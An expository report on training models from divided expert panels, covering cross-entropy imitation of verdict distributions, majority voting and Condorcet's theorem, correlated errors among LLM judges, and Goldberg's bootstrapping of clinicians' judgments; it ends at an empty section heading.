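# Imitating a divided expert panel versus surpassing it: training superhuman models when experts disagree

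## What a divided panel is and how a model learns from it

Developers often train AI models on the judgments of human experts. They have less need to do this for arithmetic or computer code, where software can check many answers. But software can't check whether a tissue sample is worrying, a research proposal deserves funding or a law is wise, so developers rely on the opinions of doctors, reviewers and economists. These experts often disagree. A model that learns to reproduce their opinions may also learn their mistakes, and it is far from clear whether it can become more reliable than they are. This matters a lot when the model is otherwise more capable than the experts, because training it to imitate them could discard any knowledge it has that they lack.

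In this report, a panel is the group of experts who each judge the same case, and each expert's answer is a verdict. The panel is divided, or split, when its verdicts differ. The verdict distribution is the share of experts who give each answer, so if three of five say yes, it is 0.6 for yes and 0.4 for no. The term also covers the wider population of experts from which the panel comes. The panel's shares may differ from the population's. For example, a panel of five cannot match a 70/30 split in the whole profession.

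### Three kinds of split

In breast screening, pathologists look at a slide of tissue and decide whether the cells show atypia, an abnormal appearance that falls short of cancer. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, El Sheikh, Mansour and colleagues (2024) asked thirteen breast-pathology experts from the United Kingdom and Ireland whether each of ten slides showed atypia. The experts all said yes to one slide and all said no to another. Their votes on the other eight ranged from 11–2 to 7–6, with two slides at 7–6. Some experts took a loss of the cells' usual orientation as a sign of atypia, while others took it as a sign against.

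The diagnosis changes the patient's follow-up. Under UK guidelines, a woman whose slide shows only harmless changes in these cells returns to routine screening. If the pathologist finds flat epithelial atypia, she has a further biopsy procedure and, if that finds no cancer, a mammogram every year for five years. The ten slides were unusually hard cases on which local reviewers had already disagreed, so the panel's 64.1% overall agreement does not show how often pathologists agree in daily practice. The evidence review *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?* reports 75.3% agreement on the diagnosis in a broader US study, in which 115 pathologists read from a set of 240 breast lesions.

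Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews of grant applications at four Norwegian funders, each giving a score from 1 (poor) to 7 (excellent). Differences between the applications, rather than who happened to review them and how, accounted for 18% to 29% of the variation in single scores, depending on the funder. The researchers had expected reviewers picked for their knowledge of the topic to agree more than general panel members, but these specialists disagreed somewhat more. Hesselberg and colleagues suggest that people who know a field well see more in a proposal that informed colleagues can legitimately dispute.

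A tally of expert votes on a policy question can also mix forecasts with moral views. In 2026 the Clark Center at the University of Chicago's business school asked its US panel of economists whether letting hospitals pay strangers for a kidney would save at least as many lives as a tax credit for donors, at lower cost. The Clark Center's *Living-Donor Kidney Transplants* lists 16 economists who agreed, 15 who were uncertain and 7 who disagreed. Their comments show that they were partly answering different questions. Maurice Obstfeld agreed that payment was more efficient "as a purely economic question". Pinelopi Goldberg disagreed because she thought cost effectiveness "the wrong metric" for a matter of moral values. Christopher Udry strongly disagreed even though he called the efficiency losses of a ban obvious.

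The answer key is missing for a different reason in each case. El Sheikh and colleagues list the lack of a "gold standard" among the limits of their study. Later events could not supply one, because the study included only patients whose follow-up procedure was benign and whose next mammogram was normal, so the outcomes were alike however the experts voted. A rejected grant proposal may never be carried out, in which case nobody learns what it would have produced. Reviewers' scores cannot simply stand in for the result either, because a literature review cited by Hesselberg and colleagues concluded that peer review is at best a weak predictor of later research performance. The kidney question is partly moral, and no trial would settle that part. A trial could in principle settle the factual part, though the Clark Center's *The Limits of Markets?* notes that Iran is the only country that allows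 payment.

Splits of this kind are common in the data that AI developers use. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 yes-or-no verdicts by 186 physicians on whether an AI system's answer to a health question met a stated criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. Most cases had only two graders, which hides a good deal of disagreement. If 70% of all physicians would say yes to a case and 30% would say no, two picked at random will still agree 58% of the time, while five will all agree only 17% of the time. Agreement between two graders is therefore weak evidence that physicians in general agree.

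### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A large language model learns in stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word across an enormous quantity of text. Anthropic's *Notice On Model Training* (2024), an archived description of how the company trains its Claude models, compares the result to a sophisticated autocomplete. The model learns facts as well as grammar, because it cannot predict the sentences of a pathology textbook well without learning some pathology.

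Fine-tuning is a later and usually much smaller round of training on chosen examples, such as questions paired with suitable answers. To teach a model from a panel, developers fine-tune it on cases paired with the experts' verdicts, and they have to decide what to do when the verdicts conflict. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a problem of collective choice, much like counting votes. Developers can keep only the most common verdict, use the vote shares as the target or, in the plainest form of imitation, train on every verdict separately.

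When fine-tuning starts, the model already has knowledge that did not come from the panel, and some of it may be relevant to cases where the panel is wrong.

### What training on verdicts aims at

Given a case, the model assigns a probability to each possible verdict. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the verdict an expert gave. The penalty is 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, and 2.30 if it was 0.1. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average penalty.

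Write p for the experts' verdict distribution on a case and q for the model's probabilities. Averaged over the experts, the penalty is a quantity called cross-entropy, and one line shows where it is lowest:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(c) log q(c) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

The sum runs over the possible verdicts c. H(p) is the entropy of the experts' verdicts, which measures how divided they are and does not depend on the model. KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the experts' shares. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals p, so the penalty is smallest when the model reproduces the verdict distribution exactly. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) use this identity in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, where they train models directly on annotators' vote shares. Training on the verdicts one at a time has the same optimum, because the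 penalties average to the same sum.

For a case on which 70% of experts say yes, the table gives the average penalty for several probabilities the model might put on yes.

| Model's probability of yes | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 |

The loss is lowest when the model gives yes a probability of 0.70. A model that is nearly certain of yes incurs a large loss because three in ten experts say no, even if yes is correct. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, which can influence training only through its effect on how the experts voted.

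In practice, a trained model only approximates p. Five verdicts on a slide can split 0.6 to 0.4 or 0.8 to 0.2, but never 0.7 to 0.3, so a model that memorised each slide would learn shares distorted by the small sample. A model that learns from many similar slides averages out these distortions and comes closer to what the whole population of experts would say. It must also be able to tell cases apart, because if two groups of slides look identical to it, the best it can do is give both the average of their vote shares.

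Later training can also undo the match. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), calibration is a natural consequence of cross-entropy training. When a model is calibrated, the answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. Pretrained language models are often well calibrated, but reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that score well, can make them less so. If a model trained on verdicts is calibrated to those verdicts, an output of 0.7 for yes is a good forecast that seven experts in ten would say yes, but a user could easily misread it as the chance that the slide shows atypia.

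### Sampling an answer or giving the top one

There are two common ways to get an answer from a model's probability distribution. One is sampling, which draws an answer at random in proportion to its probability. A model that puts 0.7 on yes will then answer yes seven times in ten, so a user who asks repeatedly will see the experts' split reproduced in the answers. The other is greedy decoding, which always gives the most probable answer. The same model will then answer yes every time.

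If the model has learned the verdict distribution perfectly, sampling from it is like asking one expert at random. Taking the top answer is like polling an unlimited number of experts and reporting the population majority, the answer most of them would give. The two methods can have quite different accuracy even though the training is the same. Many systems offer settings in between through a parameter called temperature. Lowering it towards zero makes the likelier answers even more likely.

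Drawing many samples and counting them is no way around this. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026)

A test of nine small language models shows why a majority vote over many samples on a multiple-choice question matches the model's top answer. The model computes its distribution over the answers in a single pass, and each sample is a draw from that distribution. If the distribution is 70/30 in favor of yes, a thousand draws will contain close to 700 yeses, so the majority will be the answer that the single pass already ranked first. The comparison is less simple when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, because each attempt may take a different route and no single pass contains the final distribution.

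### The 100-slide example

We rarely know the correct answers to the cases a real panel judges, so it is hard to count anyone's errors. An invented example avoids this problem. A panel of five experts judges whether each of 100 biopsy slides shows atypia. Each slide has a correct answer, fixed by assumption and hidden from both the experts and the model. The slides come in three kinds.

| Slides | Number | Chance that each expert is right | Votes in a large population, correct/wrong | Chance that five experts split |
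|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60 | 0.9 | 90/10 | 41% |
| Hard | 30 | 0.7 | 70/30 | 83% |
| Misleading | 10 | 0.3 | 30/70 | 83% |

On a hard slide the signs are faint, and experts miss them fairly often. On a misleading slide some feature points the wrong way, for instance a harmless change that looks like atypia to people with the usual training, and most experts get the slide wrong. The experts do not confer, and their verdicts on any given slide are statistically independent. They still tend to be wrong together on the misleading slides, because the same feature fools each of them. The last column adds up to about 58 slides out of 100 on which the panel will split, and about 25 of those are easy slides on which one or two experts made a mistake.

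A hard slide that shows atypia and a misleading slide that does not can each lead 70% of experts to say yes. A panel of five will divide 3–2 on 44% of such slides, 4–1 on 39%, and agree on the remaining 17%, with the same odds for both kinds. Nobody could tell the two slides apart from the votes, however many experts voted, even though yes is correct only for the first.

Cross-entropy training has the same problem. The lowest average penalty is 0.61 on each slide, reached when the model gives yes a probability of 0.7. Suppose the model learned enough pathology in pretraining to read the misleading slide correctly, and gives the correct answer, no, a probability of 0.9. Its average penalty on that slide rises to 1.64. Further training on the panel's verdicts will push that probability back towards 0.3, because most of the experts got the slide wrong.

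## Does imitation cap a model at the panel's level?

On the misleading slide, training on verdicts pulled a model that had the right answer back towards the experts' wrong one. It is tempting to conclude that a model trained on a panel can never do better than the panel. The argument for such a cap rests on four premises:

1. Training makes the model reproduce the experts' verdict distribution.
2. That distribution contains the experts' errors.
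3. The verdicts are the model's only source of information about the truth.
4. Nothing in training favours the truth where it departs from the verdicts.

If all four hold, the model seems bound to make the experts' mistakes as often as they do, with nothing to correct them.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that when experts judge an AI system's actions in advance, without seeing the consequences, performance usually hits "an impenetrable ceiling", because the system can't discover strategies that the raters undervalue. They also suggest that an agent trained to imitate the reasoning and expert answers of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem through spirits, and one trained on those of 300 years ago through Newtonian mechanics. People got past each of these views by testing it against the world, which a model trained only on the opinions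 of its time has no way to do.

### Where the premises can fail

A model that reproduces the verdict distribution perfectly can still give better answers than the experts, depending on how the developer draws answers from it. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a perfect imitator that samples its answers never scores higher than the best expert it learned from, because its score is the average of the experts' scores. An imitator that always gives its most likely answer in effect takes a majority vote, so it beats the best expert whenever that vote does. The proofs assume unlimited data and experts who are all equally likely to label any given case, but the effect also appeared in practice. Chess models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 played at around 1500 when the temperature was close to zero.

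Experts' errors do the most damage when the wrong answer is the most common one, which depends partly on who answers which question. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated experts who wrote sentences about a fictional world and held many false beliefs about it, then fine-tuned a small language model on the text. When the experts wrote mostly about topics they knew, a model trained on enough experts got nearly all the facts right, even though each expert knew at most a tenth of the facts. A panel of pathologists loses this advantage because every member judges every slide, including the kinds they are bad at. Letting them abstain might restore some of it, if they know where they are weak.

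The premise that the verdicts are the only source of information about the truth is false for any large language model whose pretraining included pathology textbooks. It is also false when developers can add an outside signal. Silver and Sutton's example is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started from about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with proof-checking software, which has no equivalent for biopsy slides.

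Even when experts are the only source, together they can supply more than any one of them knows. In another experiment by Abreu and colleagues, each simulated expert knew a separate cluster of facts, and the test questions, such as where a person's employer was born, required combining facts from two experts. The model got 34% right, and over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate fact first, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on which names appear together. Yes-or-no verdicts on slides offer much less to combine than paragraphs of facts, so I would not count on a large gain of this sort from a panel.

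The last premise, that nothing in training favours the truth, holds on the misleading slides, where the correct answer carries the higher penalty. Over all 100 slides, though, the correct answer predicts an expert's answer well, because experts give it 78% of the time. Suppose a model can read every slide correctly but can't tell which slides will fool the experts. Its average penalty is lowest when it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.78 on every slide, and its top answer is then right on all 100. If further training taught it to spot the misleading feature, it would match the votes more closely but get ten slides wrong. This may partly explain why strong models sometimes outperform the weaker supervisors that trained them. But this advantage lasts only while the model fails to learn the experts' mistakes, and a more capable model is probably better at learning them.

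### Which level is "the panel's level"?

"The panel's level" could mean the accuracy of one member, of the five members' majority vote or of the majority of the whole profession. These differ considerably in the 100-slide example. The table shows how many slides of each kind each one gets right on average.

| Source of the answer | 60 easy | 30 hard | 10 misleading | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
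| One expert, or a perfect imitator that samples | 60 × 0.9 = 54 | 30 × 0.7 = 21 | 10 × 0.3 = 3 | 78 |
| Majority of the panel of five | 60 × 0.991 = 59.5 | 30 × 0.837 = 25.1 | 10 × 0.163 = 1.6 | 86.2 |
| Population majority, or a perfect imitator that gives its top answer | 60 | 30 | 0 | 90 |
| The truth | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |

The five-member majority is right when at least three members are right. If each is right with probability p, the chance of that is

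10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For a hard slide, with p = 0.7, the three terms are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, which sum to 0.837. The sum is 0.991 for an easy slide and 0.163 for a misleading one.

The population majority is right on every easy and hard slide but gets every misleading one wrong. The panel of five does slightly better on the misleading slides because it occasionally includes three members who see through the misleading feature.

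So a model can learn from a panel that is right on 86.2% of slides and end up right on 90%. It needs no knowledge of its own, only enough similar slides to average out the noise in each set of five votes. The cap argument is wrong to place the ceiling at the training panel's accuracy. Its four premises place it at the accuracy of the population majority, which is 90%. More panel members, more slides or more samples from the model would not raise that ceiling.

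Real experts also differ in skill, so a panel's best member is yet another standard. That is the one Zhang and colleagues use.

### Agreement between annotators as a ceiling

Machine-learning researchers have often instead put the cap at the level of the annotators, the people who label the data. In an early example, *Rule Writing or Annotation*, Ngai and Yarowsky had seven graduate students mark noun phrases in newspaper sentences. The students scored between 83.9 and 92.9 out of 100 against the reference answers, and Ngai and Yarowsky treated these scores as effectively an upper bound for any system trained on the students' labels. That is too strong if some of the mistakes were random slips, which a model can average out even when all its labels come from one person.

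The better-known version of this claim concerns how often annotators agree with each other. In *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016) hypothesised that this agreement is an upper bound on a model's performance. They tested the idea on 1.6 million tweets in 13 European languages, labelled negative, neutral or positive. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement by chance. The Polish model improved until it had about 150,000 labelled tweets, then stalled at 0.536, just under the annotators' 0.571. The English model was still improving at 0.516, compared with 0.613 for the annotators.

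Other results in the same study fit the hypothesis less well. The Bulgarian model peaked at 0.378, compared with 0.367 for the annotators, and a model for tweets about Dow Jones stocks also scored slightly higher than its annotators. Mozetič and colleagues argued that the Bulgarian annotators' agreement was too low to be a good guide to the task's difficulty, and that too few of the stock tweets had two labels for a reliable estimate.

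Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to test whether agreement between annotators limits a model's performance. Two artificial annotators labelled items yes or no, each with a probability that depended on a single number attached to the item. A simple statistical model learned from 1,000 of these labels, half from each annotator. On 100 new items, the model's agreement with the annotators averaged 0.35 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while the annotators' agreement with each other averaged 0.16.

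Richie and colleagues then made the setup more realistic. They gave the annotators different thresholds for saying yes, made their answers more consistent, added noise to some models' answers and hid from the models a second number that the annotators used. In 46 of 54 combinations, the model still agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other. The exceptions were mostly cases where the hidden number mattered a lot and the model's answers were noisy. The model's advantage was larger when the annotators' thresholds differed, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than they were to each other.

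The same thing happens in the slide example. Two experts give the same verdict on 82% of easy slides and 58% of the rest, or 72.4 slides out of 100. An imitator that gives its top answer agrees with any one expert on 90% of easy slides and 70% of the rest, or 82 slides. A model that got every slide right would agree with that expert on only 78. Ranking models by agreement would therefore put the imitator first, even though it is wrong on ten slides.

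Recent measurements on real data also go against the ceiling. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) covers 14 studies in which people had coded texts. In the seven where the human coders agreed least, their alpha averaged 0.28, while all but the oldest of the language models agreed with them at 0.29 to 0.44. One group of researchers had guessed from agreement between experts that accuracy at telling normal from abnormal EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity, would top out near 90%. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (Zhu, Kandasamy and colleagues, 2024) reports 99.0% on the standard benchmark but 86.7% on a broader and more varied set of recordings, so the benchmark result probably overstates the model's accuracy.

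None of these figures shows that a model is right more often than the experts, because the models are still scored against human labels. In *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), for example, an AI system that scored scientific figures came within one point of the human raters' average score 93.4% of the time, while two raters came within one point of each other 71.5% of the time. An average varies less than a single rater's score, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable and the gap doesn't show that the system is superhuman.

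*TripScore* (2025) still calculates a "human reliability ceiling" for judgments of travel plans. The annotators chose among three answers, and pairs of them agreed 71.7% of the time. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong answers, each annotator was right 83.9% of the time. But that is the accuracy of a single annotator. On the same assumptions, a majority of three annotators would be right about 93% of the time, and a model that learned the majority answer could do better still.

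### Ability and answers

The cap argument is about the answers a model gives, but people often stretch it into a claim about what the model is able to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the risks of AI, argues against that broader claim in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He points out that predicting a text can be much harder than producing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The page's writer only had to multiply, but a model that predicts the primes from the product has to factor it. Likewise, researchers have already seen their results when they write the results section of a paper, but the model has to forecast them.

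The same goes for mistakes. Yudkowsky imagines an actress who knows someone so well that she can guess which errors they will make and act them out on stage. She need not be prone to those errors herself.

Several commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that a demanding training objective is little evidence of what a real model of limited size will learn. Very few people would expect a language model to factor large numbers in its head, however many lists of products and their prime factors it trains on. Yudkowsky answered that the post was only meant to rebut the claim that imitating human text can't give a model abilities the writers lack. I think the post does rebut that claim, but the objection is fair against any stronger reading.

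Predicting a panel's verdicts requires far less of a model than predicting the whole internet. Suppose 70% of experts wrongly say yes on a misleading slide. One model could predict that split because it recognises the change as harmless and has learned that this sort of change fools people. Another could predict it by associating the feature's appearance with a yes, without working out the correct answer. Both models would give the same probabilities on every slide and be right on 90 of the 100 slides, so a developer couldn't distinguish them by their answers alone.

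The two models need different fixes. The model that recognises the harmless change is capped only in its answers. It acts as a human simulator, reporting what people would judge true, and a different training target might get it to report what it has worked out about the other ten slides. The model that learned only the link between the feature and the votes is capped in its ability as well as its answers, and it would need a new source of information about those slides before a different target could help.

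## Random errors average out, shared errors stay

In the slide example, asking an unlimited number of experts instead of one raises the score from 78 to 90 slides out of 100. The gain comes from random errors cancelling out as the number of votes grows. The experts share the errors on the other ten slides, so more votes don't remove them. The Marquis de Condorcet published the underlying mathematics in 1785.

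### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem applies to a group voting on a question with one right and one wrong answer. Its modern form, as stated in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026), assumes that each voter is right more often than chance and that voters' errors are independent, meaning that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows.

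If each voter is independently right with probability p, the share of correct votes averages p, and with n voters it typically strays from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.7 and five voters that is 0.20, so the share often drops below a half. For 101 voters it is under 0.05, so the majority is wrong only if the share strays more than four times as far as usual. When p is 0.3, the share approaches 0.3 as voters are added, so the majority of a large panel is almost always wrong.

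| Panel size | Majority right on a hard slide | Majority right on a misleading slide | Right out of 100 slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 78 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 16.3% | 86.2 |
| 11 | 92.2% | 7.8% | 88.4 |
| 21 | 97.4% | 2.6% | 89.5 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 90 |

Disagreement is normal even when both assumptions hold. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet in 61% of cases at least two advisers are on each side. A narrow majority is less reliable, however. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall but only 84.5% when the vote is 8–6. Each vote multiplies the odds that its side is right by 0.7/0.3, so six votes on each side cancel and the remaining two give odds of about 5.4 to 1.

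That calculation assumes everyone knows the advisers are right 70% of the time on this particular question. With the 100 slides, nobody knows which kind of slide is on the screen. An 8–6 majority would then be right only about 68% of the time, because many 8–6 votes come from misleading slides.

### How correlation limits a panel

The experts in the example are right 78% of the time on average. If we applied the theorem to that average, we would expect a majority vote of five experts to be right on 92.6% of slides and a majority vote of 21 to be right on 99.8%. The true figures are 86.2% and 89.5%, because the experts' errors are correlated across the whole set, even though they vote independently on any given slide. An expert errs on 22% of slides on average, but the chance rises to 37% if a colleague has erred on the same slide, because the colleague's mistake suggests that the slide is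 hard or misleading.

The correlation between two experts' errors, taken over all 100 slides, is 0.20. Statisticians often convert such a correlation into an effective number of independent voters:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of voters and ρ is the average correlation between two voters' errors. The five experts are equivalent to 2.8 independent ones. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so even an unlimited number of experts with the same average correlation would be equivalent to only 5.1 independent ones.

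The effective number describes how much the average error rate varies from case to case. It doesn't measure the majority's accuracy, because five truly independent experts would be right on 92.6% of slides, while the unlimited panel never gets past 90%. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) states that as more samples are drawn from one model, accuracy converges to the share of questions on which the right answer is the most common one. The same limit applies to the experts, and in the slide example it is 90%.

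*SoK* (2026), a paper on economic systems for AI agents, gives a related result for panels in which each member errs with probability e, below one half, and any two members' errors have correlation ρ. Some of these panels err at least ρ × e of the time, however many members they have. An example is a panel whose members all copy a single answer in a fraction ρ of cases and vote independently in the rest. For the slides, ρ × e is about 4% but the actual floor is 10%, because the floor also depends on which cases the errors fall on.

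*Bridging Dependence* (2026) describes a standard model of correlated votes, in which an opinion leader influences the other voters. Pathologists who learned from the same textbook could have similarly correlated votes, even if they never discussed a slide.

### Shared mistakes in panels of language models

Shared errors are hard to measure without an answer key. Researchers have recently used tasks with known answers to measure shared errors in panels of language models, which developers often use as judges.

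Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority verdict of 100 people on each of 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar models could not raise this above 2.6. The models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single model on 71.8%. In a simulation, nine models with the same error rates but independent errors reached about 94%. All nine real models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes barely helped.

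When the answer key is the human majority vote, a model is marked wrong for seeing something most people missed. But the nine models did no better on a second task, choosing the better of two replies, where the key did not come from a vote and they were worth 2.0 independent votes. Kohli also estimates that ten human annotators are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, about twice as many as the models. This comparison favors people, because any mistake that most of them made went into the key as the right answer.

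More capable models still share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that a panel of ten judges, built from five small open models with two prompt styles each, was equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right on 91% to 93% of the same kind of task. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. In a second dataset, their majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly below their average individual accuracy of 71%.

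*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong, as do models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues could not identify the cause. Some of these shared "errors" may be mistakes in the answer key, which good models would all contradict. Low correlation also doesn't make a panel accurate by itself. The ten small judges were far more independent than the three leading ones, but their majority was right only 60% of the time, compared with 93% for the leading judges.

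Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared the vote shares of 32 models with those of the human annotators on three tasks. The models' shares were about as close to the human shares as those of 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would be. Li and colleagues estimate that an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only 2.4 to 4.0 people, so the 32 had already reached 94% to 96% of that limit. Different models would help a little. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the strongest members with lower-ranked models raised the majority's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, because the strong models' votes had duplicated each other.

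Two more studies find the same pattern in legal questions and forecasting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models get a legal question wrong, they choose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but with 15 models choosing among a few options, one will often be right by luck. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

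### Why the kind of question matters

Panels do much better when their members' wrong answers tend to differ, as in calculations, where two models that make different slips rarely arrive at the same wrong number. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had several independently trained models each solve a problem once and took the most common answer. On 30 competition mathematics problems, this picked the right answer from a pool of 12 candidates 56.7% of the time, the best result possible with that pool. A majority vote among the 12 candidates, which all came from a single model, was right 36.7% of the time.

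Liu defines a shared-error floor as the probability that every panel member gives the same wrong answer. It is the chance that all of them err, multiplied by the chance that, when they do, they all give the same answer. In Liu's panel, the floor was 0% to 0.4% on three sets of mathematics problems, 3.0% on graduate-level science questions and 14.3% on a broad knowledge test with ten options per question.

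A yes-or-no verdict is the worst case, because everyone who errs gives the same answer. The panel of five will be unanimous and wrong on about 1.75 of the 100 slides, nearly all of them misleading, compared with 0.05 if errors were independent and average accuracy were the same. About one unanimous verdict in 24 is wrong, so a developer who trained only on slides without disagreement would still be training on those errors.

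### Goldberg's 29 clinicians

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tried to remove random errors from a single expert's ratings, without averaging across people or using any correct answers. An experienced clinician may rate the same patient differently after a poor night's sleep. Goldberg reasoned that a formula fitted to the clinician's ratings would keep the clinician's usual way of judging and drop such fluctuations.

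The data came from 861 psychiatric patients at seven hospitals and clinics, each with a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Each patient had a profile of 11 scores from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a psychological questionnaire. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists rated every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg then fitted a linear regression, which finds the 11 weights that make a weighted sum of the scores match that person's ratings as closely as possible. Goldberg used the diagnoses only after the fitting, to check whether each psychologist or their formula was more accurate.

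| Source of the rating | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Model of the typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Model of the averaged panel | 0.33 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Most accurate model of a psychologist | 0.43 |
| Simple formula based on real diagnoses | 0.44 |
| Best possible linear formula for these patients | 0.46 |

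The formula beat the psychologist it came from in 86% of cases. The result was the same when Goldberg fitted each formula to half the patients and tested it on the other half, and it fell to 72% when he fitted them to only a tenth. However, the gains were small, and all these correlations are modest. Accuracy was also measured against a clinical diagnosis rather than an independently established fact.

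Averaging the 29 psychologists' ratings helped more than modelling one psychologist. Modelling the average lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.33. Goldberg concluded that pooling is probably the stronger method when there are enough experts, but that it is expensive because every expert has to judge every case. A model of the pooled ratings does nearly as well and can rate new patients at almost no cost, which is encouraging for developers who want to train a model on a panel.

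### The lens-model equation

Goldberg explained these numbers with the lens-model equation, which splits a judge's accuracy into parts. In words:

accuracy = (match of weights × predictability × consistency) + a remainder

The match of weights is how closely the judge's formula agrees with the best formula for the real diagnoses. Predictability is how well a linear formula can predict those diagnoses at best. Consistency is how closely the judge's ratings follow the judge's own formula. The remainder is what the judge gets right that a weighted sum cannot capture, such as noticing an unusual combination of scores.

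For the typical psychologist, the first part is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77, or 0.24, and the remainder adds about 0.04. The formula is perfectly consistent, so its accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. It loses the remainder but gains 0.07 from consistency. The average of all 29 psychologists already had a consistency of 0.89 because their individual fluctuations had cancelled, so a formula for the average gained less from consistency than it lost with the remainder.

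When Goldberg averaged the 29 psychologists, the match of weights rose only from 0.68 to 0.72. If each had weighted the scores wrongly in a different way, averaging should have brought this number much closer to 1, so most of the mismatch must have been common to the group. This shared error is the counterpart of the misleading slides, and it accounts for most of the gap between 0.35 and 0.46. Goldberg quotes a warning from a 1965 book by Cronbach and Gleser that a simulation of judges who have "common misconceptions" will copy these too. The formula that reached 0.44 avoided these misconceptions because it was derived from real diagnoses.

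### Does the result hold elsewhere?

Psychologists call it bootstrapping when a model of a judge replaces the judge. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies covering 52 judgment tasks, from medical diagnosis to weather forecasting. The models beat the judges on 42 of the tasks, with an average gain in correlation of 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, and the confidence interval for experts included zero.

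After a correction for measurement error and similar distortions, the average gain rose to 0.23, and experts then benefited more than novices. That analysis used fewer tasks, so the two results aren't directly comparable, and it remains unclear how much true experts gain. An earlier review, *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), covered 259 tasks, including laboratory ones. The average correlation with the right answers was 0.55 for the judges and 0.64 for their models.

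Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, knew of one published exception to the finding that a linear model of a judge predicts better than the judge. Libby had asked 43 loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and 77% of them beat the models of their own judgments. Goldberg later rescaled some highly skewed financial ratios and reanalysed the data, and 72% of the models then beat their officers.

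Dawes also points out that if the usual explanation is right, and the model wins because it distils the judge's policy, it should beat linear formulas that have nothing to do with the judge. In a study of graduate admissions, a formula that gave equal weight to test scores, grades and the quality of the applicant's college had a correlation of 0.48 with later faculty ratings, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's own ratings. Some of the success of bootstrapping may therefore come from the simple form of the formula and have little to do with the expert.

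Goldberg's formulas are weighted sums of 11 scores, which are too simple to copy a judge's more unusual habits, good or bad. A large fine-tuned language model can copy those habits, so it would keep the useful judgment that the formulas lost but also learn more of the judges' shared mistakes.

### Imitators that beat every expert

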